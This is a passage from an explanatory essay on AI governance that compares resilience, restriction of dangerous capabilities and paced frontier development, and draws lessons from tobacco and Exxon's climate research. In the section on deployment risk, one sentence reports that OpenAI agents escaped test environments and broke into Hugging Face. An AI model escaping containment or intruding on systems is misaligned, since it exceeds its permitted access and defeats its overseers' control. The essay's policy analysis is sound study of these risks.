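A slow takeoff also gives bad arrangements time to become difficult to change. Collingridge (1980), a British scholar of technology, described this problem as the dilemma of control. In a passage that *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies to AI, he wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. A school district can easily turn down an AI tutor before buying it. Five years later it may have fewer teachers and a curriculum built around the software, so it might keep the tutor even if pupils were learning less.

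A gradual takeoff moves society from the first half of this dilemma towards the second. The extra years help if people learn about the harms before they become too dependent on AI to act.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* (Parson, 2016) restates the dilemma as a tension between knowledge and control, and finds that it is real but far from absolute. Governments let millions of polluting cars onto the road before controlling their emissions, but they did eventually catch up. The pollutants were familiar, and the environment could withstand the delay. Engineers could not fully predict rare disasters in nuclear power and aviation, but competent organisations ran a limited number of facilities or standardised systems, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety rules. When some biologists feared that early experiments with recombinant DNA might be catastrophic, a moratorium held while experts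 assessed the risk. Parson admits that the good outcome in that case could have been luck.

He counts AI among the hard cases because it is a loosely defined set of capabilities whose risks depend heavily on what people do with them. Rules for such technologies can easily restrict the wrong things. Training the most capable models looks more like nuclear power, because it takes enormous data centres that few companies can afford, but using AI looks more like his hard cases. A growing share of the risk comes from use as cheaper models spread.

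Collingridge wanted people to make decisions that they could later reverse or correct, rather than rely on better prediction. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars often cite his dilemma but neglect his remedies, which include keeping several technical options open, making systems tolerant of error and managing how entrenched a technology becomes. A hospital could follow this advice by keeping enough trained staff to work without its AI, but that costs money, which a competing hospital could save by letting those skills lapse.

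Parson would also intervene before the evidence is complete and let expert regulators tighten or loosen the rules as they learn. He accepts that this would take some authority away from elected bodies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly warns that early design choices shape later problems and that the chance to set up effective rules may not last. The report adds that without new rules, a technology is still governed because courts apply existing law to it, as they did when the United States prosecuted Robert Morris for releasing an early internet worm.

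### An illustrative calculation

If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 2% each year, a number invented for illustration, the chance of getting through ten years without one would be 0.98^10, or about 82%. The total risk would be about 18%, even though no single year would look decisive.

If people instead learn enough each year to halve the risk, it is 2% in the first year, 1% in the second and 0.5% in the third. The ten-year total falls to about 4%, with three quarters of that in the first two years. The table adds two less convenient cases.

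| How the yearly risk changes | Risk in year ten | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2% | 2% | 18% |
| Halves every year | 0.004% | 4% |
| Stays at 2% for five years, then halves every year | 0.06% | 11% |
| Rises by a fifth every year | 10% | 42% |

In this model, time alone does not reduce the risk. If the yearly risk stays constant, extending the period to twenty years raises the total risk to 33%. If the yearly risk keeps halving, ten more years add almost nothing to the total. The total is also much higher when learning comes late than when it comes early.

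The last row matters because AI is becoming more capable, and more capable systems can do more damage. If rising capability doubles the underlying risk every year while learning halves it, the two cancel out. Each year is then as risky as the first, even though people are learning very quickly, and the total is back to 18%.

People learn little about the level of risk from years without a catastrophe. Someone who thinks the annual risk is equally likely to be 2% or 0.2% should still put about a 45% chance on the higher figure after ten years without a catastrophe. To learn faster, they need evidence from deliberate tests and smaller failures, and institutions willing to act on it.

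The model treats each year's risk as unaffected by earlier damage, contrary to Kasirzadeh's theory of accumulative risk. It also assumes that a catastrophe happens in a particular year, which makes it a poor fit for gradual disempowerment. It doesn't distinguish the danger of building stronger AI from the danger from existing AI.

### How much a year of learning buys

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates those two dangers. "State hazard" builds up for every month that people operate a system of a given capability, so going slowly adds to it. "Step hazard" comes from each advance to a stronger and less familiar system, and depends on how far capability rises, not how long the rise takes. Slowing down therefore increases the total hazard unless safety research reduces the hazards enough to compensate.

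Existing dangers can also make delay risky. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) that if any risky technology already exists, faster development can lower total risk by bringing protective technologies sooner and by making societies richer, and so more willing to pay for safety.

Gan's main example starts with a 75% chance of catastrophe during an 18-month takeoff. A one-year pause at the beginning, with safety research continuing as usual, cuts this to 40%. Both percentages are judgments borrowed from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the productivity of safety research to fit them. The example therefore can't show that a pause would work so well, but it does show that the result depends on how productive safety research is. If safety research were half as productive and the starting risk were still 75%, the same formula would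 give a risk of about 57% with the pause. If safety research achieved nothing, the pause would raise the risk slightly, to almost 76%.

Nobody has measured this productivity, and much of the disagreement over how long a slowdown should last stems from different assumptions about it. Amodei hopes to gain enough time for risk prevention to keep up. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) expects that making the risk very small would take many years.

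In Bostrom's model, the longest waits are justified when safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow, because very fast progress makes a long delay unnecessary and very slow progress usually makes it pointless. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, who keep dying of ordinary causes while they wait. He assumes they have 40 years left on average but would have about 1,400 if superintelligence went well. Under those assumptions, launching at once is better than never launching unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%. Anyone who also cares about future generations would accept far less risk.

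Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest in the first weeks or months after AGI exists, when researchers can finally test the actual system. So he often favours reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before deploying it. But in Gan's example, an early pause adds little risk because the first systems are not very dangerous, while three quarters of the risk at full speed falls in the last three months. Researchers may therefore learn fastest when each extra month is most dangerous and the developer has the most to gain by carrying on.

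## The policy dispute over resilience, restriction and slower development

Governments that doubt whether safety research can keep up with AI have three broad options. They can prepare society to absorb harm and recover from it (resilience), limit who obtains dangerous capabilities (nonproliferation), or slow the growth of frontier capability without stopping it (pacing). A country could do some of each, but the policies sometimes conflict. For instance, openly releasing a powerful model makes it available to both defenders and attackers.

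### Resilience and AI as normal technology

The fullest case for resilience is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because diffusion is slow even when capabilities improve quickly. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity statistics. The gains came once factory owners redesigned their buildings and reorganised their workers around production lines.

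Safety concerns also slow adoption. The software company Epic built a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which partly gave away the answer in testing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such failures to keep institutions cautious about letting AI make important decisions. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* adds court cases, legal compliance and old computer systems to the list of obstacles.

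Slow adoption offers little protection against misuse, so Narayanan and Kapoor would also spread defences across society. Government restrictions on access to dangerous biological materials, for example, work equally well whether a terrorist learned from AI or a textbook.

Some of their proposals should help whatever AI turns out to be like, including protecting the free press, building technical expertise in government, requiring developers to report failures, and encouraging defenders to use AI. They are more cautious about promoting open models and competition, because both could make a superintelligence harder to control. This is a significant concession, since it means part of the resilience programme is safe only if they are right about AI.

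Their main objection to nonproliferation is that it creates single points of failure. If only a few companies are allowed to build powerful models, many products will depend on the same ones, and a single flaw could expose them all. Computer worms spread in a similar way in the 2000s because so many people used Microsoft Windows. A leaked model or a cheaper training method could also suddenly make the restriction ineffective, and a society that had relied on it would have few other defences.

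### Critics who accept the economics

The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs and growth but not about safety. He argues that AI is unlike earlier technologies because it can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers didn't expect. He thinks this could justify "extraordinary" government action, such as preventing companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

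Kapoor and Narayanan responded in a 2026 essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it targets harms that haven't happened yet, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for them, or bypasses the normal process of making law. Such measures can be justified, but they need stronger reasons. Testing models before release ranks low on this scale and could give defenders more time. Requiring a licence for every new model would rank much higher.

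They also point to the American government's attempts to control encryption software, which it feared would help criminals. Courts and later administrations reversed most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The example shows that governments can overestimate a danger and underestimate the harm a restriction does. It is less useful for judging a technology that might help someone start a pandemic, since private messages between criminals could never do that much damage.

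Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge the biggest practical problem with resilience, which is that it requires legislatures to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals, schools and power companies to improve their defences. The American government is not good at this kind of work, and they suspect this is one reason restricting a few AI companies looks attractive. They would rather fix normal policymaking, but if the government can't do that in time, it will not achieve much resilience.

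Their claim that the risks come mainly from deploying AI, not from developing it, also looks weaker than it did in 2025. Parrack (2026) recounts in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face had escaped from test environments, so the break-in did not depend on any customer adopting them first.

### Adapting to capabilities that have spread

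*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a systematic way to look for defences. It describes harm as a chain of five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, this causes initial harm, and wider damage follows. Rules about models mostly affect the first two steps. Adaptation means reducing harm at the last three.

If a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick an arms manufacturer's employees into giving away their passwords, the company could respond in three ways, which Bernardi et al. call avoidance, defence and remedy. For avoidance, it could make employees' contact details harder to find, so that the criminal can target fewer of them. For defence, it could train employees to recognise the emails and let only a few people open the most sensitive files. For remedy, it could plant false documents among the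 real ones, so that the stolen information is less useful if the criminal gets in anyway.

Adaptation becomes more important as models get cheaper. The computing needed to train GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Rules for every model above a fixed level of capability would have to cover more and more small developers, and eventually perhaps individuals.

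The method also applies to slower harms, such as institutions handing too many decisions to AI. Bernardi and colleagues suggest limiting automation in high-stakes roles until AI has proved trustworthy, requiring human oversight, and removing AI decision-makers that cause harm. They offer these measures as examples and do not assess how well they would work. Removing AI decision-makers could be hard if institutions have let the necessary human skills lapse, which would be an example of Collingridge's dilemma.

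### Restriction and the adaptation buffer

The argument for restriction is strongest when a single successful attack could kill thousands or millions of people. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose three kinds of control to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other malicious actors. Governments would track advanced chips, developers would secure their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and technical safeguards would make models less likely to help with attacks.

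In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner accepts that AI may make such attacks much easier and that society isn't ready for them. But she thinks that trying to indefinitely stop dangerous capabilities from spreading would be both ineffective and oppressive. Monitoring the most advanced models at any given time is feasible because only a few companies can afford to train them. A fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, is much harder to control because the cost of reproducing it keeps falling.

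Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear weapon took less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants but would eventually have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner instead proposes using the time before a capability spreads. She calls the interval between its appearance in frontier models and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During that interval, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments can lengthen this buffer by delaying widespread access or by forecasting the capability earlier. So she supports some restriction as a way to gain time.

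#### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a frontier model becomes able in January to find a certain kind of flaw in hospital software, and a freely available model can do the same in September, which leaves a buffer of eight months. The supplier needs one month to find the flaws and two to write and test the repairs, and hospitals then need six months to install them. The whole process takes nine months, so some hospitals will still be vulnerable when the free model arrives.

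Delaying the free model by two months would solve the problem. An early warning would too, if it let hospitals prepare and cut installation from six months to four. Giving the supplier an even better model might not help much, because finding the flaws takes only one month.

Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what a repair fixed. A hospital that is slow to install the repair could therefore be in more danger as soon as the supplier releases it, long before September.

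Some software updates itself within days, but much hospital equipment does not. Kapoor and Narayanan also worry about schools, power grids and small government agencies. They think the AI industry's efforts to help defenders, such as Project Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants, are important but insufficient.

Fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks, are a hopeful precedent for defenders. For years they have been far better than people at finding some flaws, and anyone can download them. Defenders ended up benefiting most, partly because they have better access to their own systems. But there was also a period when teenagers could bring down major websites, so defenders may win in the end and still suffer a lot of damage first.

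#### How long the buffer lasts

Toner wrote that a capability that once required a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. Kapoor and Narayanan think that the most capable open models are at most a few months behind the frontier, and they use this as an argument against relying on restriction. The argument is good, but such a short lag also leaves less time to build resilience, which makes their own policy harder to carry out.

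Biological defences could take much longer than software repairs. Toner suggested stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. She believed the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices create known pathogens. If new defences take years and the buffer lasts months, restricting access to the most dangerous biological capabilities could be worth major sacrifices, even though it won't work forever.

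International cooperation could help slow the spread. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese participants in a regular dialogue, considers whether the two countries could work together against misuse by groups such as terrorists. This would be more limited than agreeing on how fast each country may develop AI.

Toner admits that her strategy might fail if AI advanced very quickly, or if a new technique suddenly made already downloaded models much more dangerous. She is also much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, because humanity has no experience with that problem. She has found that many supporters of nonproliferation worry about loss of control at least as much as terrorism, and only want to delay the spread of new capabilities by a year or two, so the practical disagreement with them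 is fairly small.

### Pacing the frontier

Pacing is meant mainly to reduce the danger of losing control of AI. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, says that developing AI safely depends on progress in safety research, the ability to evaluate risks, and the ability to restrain capabilities when necessary. Pacing is an attempt to provide the last of these.

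Amodei thought that calls to slow down made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He now believes that an extra year or two of alignment research on current models could greatly reduce the risk. His September plan has three steps:

1. Frontier developers give embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees.
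2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Embedded evaluators are outside specialists, from organisations such as METR, who work inside a company. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished products. Government supervisors sometimes work alongside bank staff in much the same way. METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic suggests that evaluators may learn much more from this access than the public does.

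#### From a plan to legislation

In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five principles for legislation. The first three would require companies to assess the risks of new frontier models, submit them to outside testing and auditing, and admit embedded evaluators.

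The fourth is a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to enhance future ones. The fifth is pacing development directly. Amodei favours blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports this and Amodei's view that obeying the new rules shouldn't protect companies from being sued for carelessness.

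Anthropic has taken some steps voluntarily. It has started working with embedded evaluators, a practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also encourages other companies to adopt. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving capabilities. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

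The main purpose of the six-week pause in pretraining was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident prompted it. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

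### The AI Futures Project's objections

Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run is long by the standards of competition between AI developers, but it may hardly change when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, reports that the group's model gives a median delay of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continued in the meantime, and the later run can use any findings from it.

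The group has made similar estimates for stronger measures:

| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait throughout the takeoff | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research from January 2027 | A runaway loop of AI improving AI | About a year |

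These figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how AI improves AI, so the ranking is more informative than the exact numbers. The delay would do very little to slow AI down, but the figures don't measure everything it might achieve. If six weeks of security work prevented a foreign government from stealing the model, the delay would be worthwhile even if it didn't slow AI down at all.

#### Limiting research directly

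The cap in the last row comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). Companies would record how they use their chips, and independent auditors would check the records. In an illustrative example, a company cuts the share of its computing power used for capabilities research from 64% to 19% and serves more customers instead. The company can then keep earning money from its existing models while developing new ones more slowly.

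Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that auditing matters because a company could evade almost any limit by doing forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Classifying the work is harder. Larsen and Dean would count safety research as capabilities research if it also makes models more capable, but they admit that many cases are borderline.

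Amodei's approach of blocking inadequately protected models could come too late. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. By the time a model is blocked, the company might have discovered dangerous methods that others could steal, even if it never deployed the model. Westover also thinks nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a highly capable model is safe. Under commercial pressure, auditors might approve dangerous models and make them look safer than they are.

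Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, say that a limit on risk would be the ideal rule if assessors could apply it well. Their example is a limit of less than 1% existential risk per company per month, but even that could add up to about 11% over a year.

#### The case for international agreement

America leads China by only months, but Lifland thinks a slowdown of many years is needed, so a unilateral slowdown probably wouldn't gain enough time. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown.

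If China refused, he would have America resume as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China down. Westover's version of this fallback includes sabotage, which could provoke retaliation and make any later agreement much harder to reach.

Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Parrack thinks the United States could slow down at least somewhat without falling behind, because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues add that a domestic slowdown would leave Chinese companies with fewer American advances to copy or steal.

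America's compute advantage protects it only if export controls hold and companies secure their models. The advantage also doesn't resolve Gan's worry that a rival could secretly restart development after a long pause. A longer slowdown depends more on verification.

### Other doubts about pacing

Supporters of pacing often mean different things by it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, likes the aim of matching the speed of AI to what institutions can handle, but complains that nobody knows how it would work in practice. The policy writer Dean Ball signed an open letter about pacing alongside over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes Ball describing a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. People who agree with Ball and people who agree with Lifland could both sign a letter in favour of pacing and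 then oppose each other's legislation.

Pacing could also increase the power of leading companies. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2026), objects to Anthropic using its best model for frontier research while preventing others from doing the same. He argues that a company serious about slowing down would do the opposite. A waiting period partly addresses this objection because it restricts the developer's own use of a new model.

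AI progress may not speed up enough to need slowing. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will keep progress closer to linear than explosive, even with AI doing much of the research. If so, slowing development would reduce the danger less and still delay the benefits. Some measures of AI progress have recently accelerated, which is evidence against this view but not strong evidence that an explosion is coming.

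Slowing down might also be difficult to reverse. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI depends on investors' enthusiasm, so a pause could scare them away and end progress for a long time. This is a bigger problem for a complete pause than for a cap that lets companies keep selling AI. Mowshowitz, by contrast, worries about speeding up. Anthropic hopes that staying at the frontier will encourage rivals to copy its safety practices, but Mowshowitz thinks those practices are so inadequate that spreading them doesn't justify a faster race.

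### When each policy would be best

Resilience would be the best priority if dangerous capabilities will spread soon whatever governments do, defenders can benefit from AI as much as attackers, and people can keep control of advanced systems. The falling cost of AI is good evidence for the first condition. The second probably holds more in some cases than others. A browser company can protect millions of users with one update, whereas thousands of hospitals have to act separately. Governments would also have to get much better at paying for defences before a disaster.

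Restriction makes most sense when an attack would be catastrophic, defences take a long time to build, and the attacker needs something that governments or companies can control. Engineered pathogens may meet these conditions for a while. Ordinary cybercrime mostly doesn't, because capable models are already easy to get.

Slower development is the best policy only if much of the danger comes from frontier development itself and researchers can use the extra time to make it safer. Other companies and countries must also slow down or remain far enough behind. A country that believes all this could still need resilience and restriction, because slowing the frontier does not stop existing capabilities from spreading.

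Some measures are useful under all three policies. Independent testing can show defenders what to prepare for, identify which capabilities need restricting, and help decide how fast development should go. Serious-incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers help reveal when a policy is failing. Better security for model weights prolongs an adaptation buffer and makes it harder for rivals to exploit a slowdown. Stronger defences for hospitals and power grids would be worth having even if AI progress stopped.

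Supporters of resilience, restriction and slower development stop agreeing when a test finds something dangerous in a model. Someone who favours resilience would want to warn defenders and help them prepare, while someone who favours restriction would also want to keep the model from spreading. A supporter of slower development might want the developer to stop using the model even in its own research, and would have to persuade it to do so while its competitors were still using their own models.

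## Lessons from tobacco and climate change

When research shows that a product is dangerous, the company that sells it has a financial reason to dispute the result. Cigarette makers did so for half a century, and the oil company Exxon spent decades casting doubt on climate science that its own researchers had helped to produce. In both cases, effective rules came long after there was strong evidence. Governments acted much faster on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, so long delays are not inevitable.

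### Tobacco, from evidence to rules

In 1939, two American surgeons published evidence linking smoking to lung cancer. Much stronger evidence came in 1950 from case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease with similar people who don't. In Britain, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill questioned 649 men with lung cancer and 649 men in hospital with other illnesses. Only 2 of the cancer patients were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others. The odds of being in the cancer group were about 14 times as high for smokers as for non-smokers.

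A study of this kind can't rule out a hidden common cause. Some scientists suggested, for example, that the same genes might make people want to smoke and give them cancer. In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed that if smokers have nine times the lung cancer risk of nonsmokers, a hidden factor can account for the whole difference only if it is at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody had found such a factor. Doll and Hill had also followed tens of thousands of British doctors for several years, and the smokers died of lung cancer far more often than the nonsmokers.

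The industry had organised its response by then. According to PBS's *A Council of War*, the heads of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953. With the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which they announced the next month in an advertisement titled "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". It ran in more than 400 newspapers, according to TobaccoTactics' *Hill & Knowlton*. Its main assurance, reproduced in slides from the University of Southern California, was "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health."

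In 1964 the Surgeon General, the American government's chief public health official, reported that smoking causes lung cancer. Congress required warnings on cigarette packs from 1966 and banned broadcast advertising from 1971. Smoking then declined slowly, by about half a percentage point a year. In *Smokers scarce in America, 50 yrs after health warning*, Sheridan (2014) reports that the share of Americans who smoke fell from 42% in 1964 to 18% fifty years later. The U.S. Government Publishing Office, summarising a later Surgeon General's report, attributes more than 20 million premature American deaths since 1964 to smoking.

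The companies changed their behavior only after they were sued. In 1998 the largest of them settled with 46 states, agreeing to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to restrict their marketing. According to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*, the settlement also dissolved three industry research bodies, including the successor to the 1954 committee. The federal government sued in 1999, and in 2006 a judge ordered the companies to publish corrections. They appealed, and according to *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults*, the first corrections appeared in newspapers and on prime-time television in November 2017, 67 years after the 1950 studies.

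International rules also came late. In 2003, countries adopted a tobacco convention, the first global health treaty, after negotiations led by the World Health Organization (WHO).

### How funded doubt worked

*The science of spin* defines manufactured doubt as the deliberate misrepresentation of knowable facts to promote an agenda. The tobacco industry manufactured doubt partly by funding research. John Hill, the head of Hill & Knowlton, persuaded the companies that funding research was better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. They could then amplify scientists who were sceptical of the link between tobacco and disease, and present the question as an open controversy.

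Much of the research was real but irrelevant. TobaccoTactics quotes a 1963 document from the law firm Covington & Burling, which described most of the committee's work as "not designed to specifically test the anti-cigarette theory". A study of how cells grow, for instance, could be sound without bearing on whether cigarettes were killing people. The companies could still cite it as evidence of good faith and say more research was needed. The European Environment Agency adds that lawyers and executives, not scientists, controlled the design, conduct and publication of the industry's research.

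Under this strategy, smokers who wanted to carry on only had to hear that experts disagreed, so the companies never had to show that cigarettes were safe. American cigarette consumption dipped in the early 1950s, when news of the cancer studies spread, and then climbed to a peak in the early 1960s. This recovery is consistent with the campaign having worked, but the companies were also advertising filter cigarettes as safer, so it is hard to say how much manufactured doubt contributed.

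Researchers published the first study based on internal tobacco industry documents in 1995. Such documents showed that the companies had known their products were dangerous and addictive. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* also describes a 1989 planning document, written for a major British tobacco company, which shows that the companies knew their voluntary agreements on labelling and marketing didn't work. They promoted these agreements anyway, to head off binding rules and gain access to governments. British children still saw plenty of tobacco marketing after the industry agreed to restrict it.

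A voluntary promise is therefore weak evidence of safety unless outsiders can check whether the company keeps it. AI companies lobby over their own regulation and have a similar incentive to play down harm, though that incentive is not evidence that a company has misled anyone.

### Which measures cut smoking

The evidence is strongest for higher prices. *Population-level interventions for the primary prevention of dementia* gives the usual estimate that a 10% price rise reduces tobacco consumption by 4% to 5%. Governments have used tobacco taxes less than they could. According to a study that Hefler (2024) describes in *Tobacco control policy and regulation from diverse perspectives and contexts*, tax changes between 2014 and 2020 cut world cigarette consumption by about 3%, but the best available tax policies would have cut it by about 21%.

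*The effects of tobacco control policies on global smoking prevalence*, by Flor, Reitsma and colleagues (2021), is the broadest comparison of different measures, covering 175 countries from 2009 to 2017. The WHO scores each country's rules from 2 (weakest) to 5 (strictest). Each extra point was associated with a relative fall in the share of people who smoke of about 1.0% for smoking bans, 2.1% for health warnings and 1.8% for advertising bans. Moving from the weakest to the strictest rules on all three would therefore cut that share by about 14%, for example from 20% to about 17%.

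Flor and colleagues also estimated how many people would have been smoking in 2017 if 155 countries had followed different policies:

| Policy | Change from the actual 924 million smokers |
|---|---|
| Rules and affordability stay as they were in 2008 | 30 million more |
| A pack costs at least $7.73, adjusted for local purchasing power | 53 million fewer |
| Strictest smoking bans, warnings and advertising bans | 49 million fewer |
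| Higher price and strictest rules together | 100 million fewer |

These figures come from correlations between policy and smoking. Strict rules may be easier to pass in countries where smoking is already losing favour, in which case the figures overstate the rules' effect. Estimates for single measures also vary. *Comparison of smoking prevalence in Canada* uses a model that assumes a well-enforced ban in all indoor workplaces cuts smoking by 6%, about twice what Flor and colleagues' figures imply for the strictest public smoking bans.

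Even if every country had adopted the full package of tobacco control measures in 2009, almost 90% of smokers would still have been smoking eight years later. The measures work, but slowly, and a billion people already smoke.

### What Exxon knew about warming

The international response to climate change began in 1988, when two UN bodies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess the science. The 1992 climate convention committed countries to preventing dangerous interference with the climate but set no binding limits on emissions. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding limits, but only for rich countries. The United States never ratified it, and emissions from developing countries, especially China, grew rapidly.

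Exxon had been studying global warming since the 1970s. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) examined over a hundred internal documents and scientific papers and found 16 temperature projections made between 1977 and 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of them, usually with academic partners. On average, the projections showed warming of 0.20°C per decade, about the same as independent scientists projected.

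Ten of the 16 projections (63%) matched the warming that followed, within the margin of error. Twelve matched after Supran and colleagues allowed for differences between the greenhouse gas levels each model assumed and the actual levels. Some documents contained several projections based on different emissions, and counting each graph or table once gives 10 matches out of 12 (83%).

They also gave each projection a "skill score", which is 100% for a perfect projection and zero for one no more accurate than assuming that temperatures won't change. A projection with a quarter of that assumption's error would score 75%. Exxon's own models averaged 72%. The projections that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

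The company's public statements were very different. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that science could not confirm that fossil fuels had caused any significant warming. In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, was still stressing uncertainty about the main causes of climate change.

Two of the study's three authors disclose that they have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns against them. Their involvement matters little for the temperature comparison, which anyone can repeat, but it matters more for their account of the company's motives. Five of the 12 documents with projections were published papers, so Exxon did not keep all its science secret. Its managers could not have known in 1982 how accurate the projections would turn out to be, but they knew that their own scientists took the danger seriously, while the public was told something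 different.

### Why waiting made action harder

While governments negotiated, companies kept building power stations, pipelines and oil fields designed to run for decades. Suppose electricity from a new coal plant costs $80 per megawatt-hour, half for construction and half for fuel and operation, and electricity from a new solar plant costs $60. A company choosing what to build would choose solar. If it has already built the coal plant, though, closing it saves only the $40 for fuel and operation. The company will keep burning coal unless a tax or regulation adds at least $20 to that cost.

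Jobs have a similar effect. When a coal mine closes, people in one town lose their wages and know whom to blame, while the benefits of lower emissions are spread over the whole world and mostly arrive later. Countries that depend on oil exports have even more to lose, and a single country can block a decision at UN climate summits.

This is Collingridge's dilemma on a very large scale. Many of these plants and jobs didn't exist in 1988, and those that did were closer to the end of their working lives than later ones. Each year of delay increased the number of people with something to lose.

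### The Paris review cycle

The 2015 Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own target, which allowed almost every country to join. To make up for weak early targets, countries must submit new pledges every five years, and each pledge should go further than the last. Two years before new pledges are due, a "global stocktake" assesses how far the world is from the agreement's goals of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. The first stocktake ended in 2023. Countries face no penalties for missing a target, so the cycle relies on publicity and pressure from other countries.

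So far, it has not tightened pledges nearly enough. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints a summary by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which found that only about two thirds of countries had submitted new pledges. UNEP also concluded that warming will now exceed 1.5°C for some time. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) compares those pledges with the cuts needed to keep the excess as small as possible and bring warming back to 1.5°C by 2100:

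| Year | Cut needed, relative to 2025 | Cut if countries keep their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 18% | 5% to 8% |
| 2035 | 45% | 11% to 15% |

The world will warm by about 2.6°C this century if countries fulfil their pledges, and by 2.8°C under current policies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C* reports that delay adds about 0.1°C to peak warming for every five years that emissions stay at today's level.

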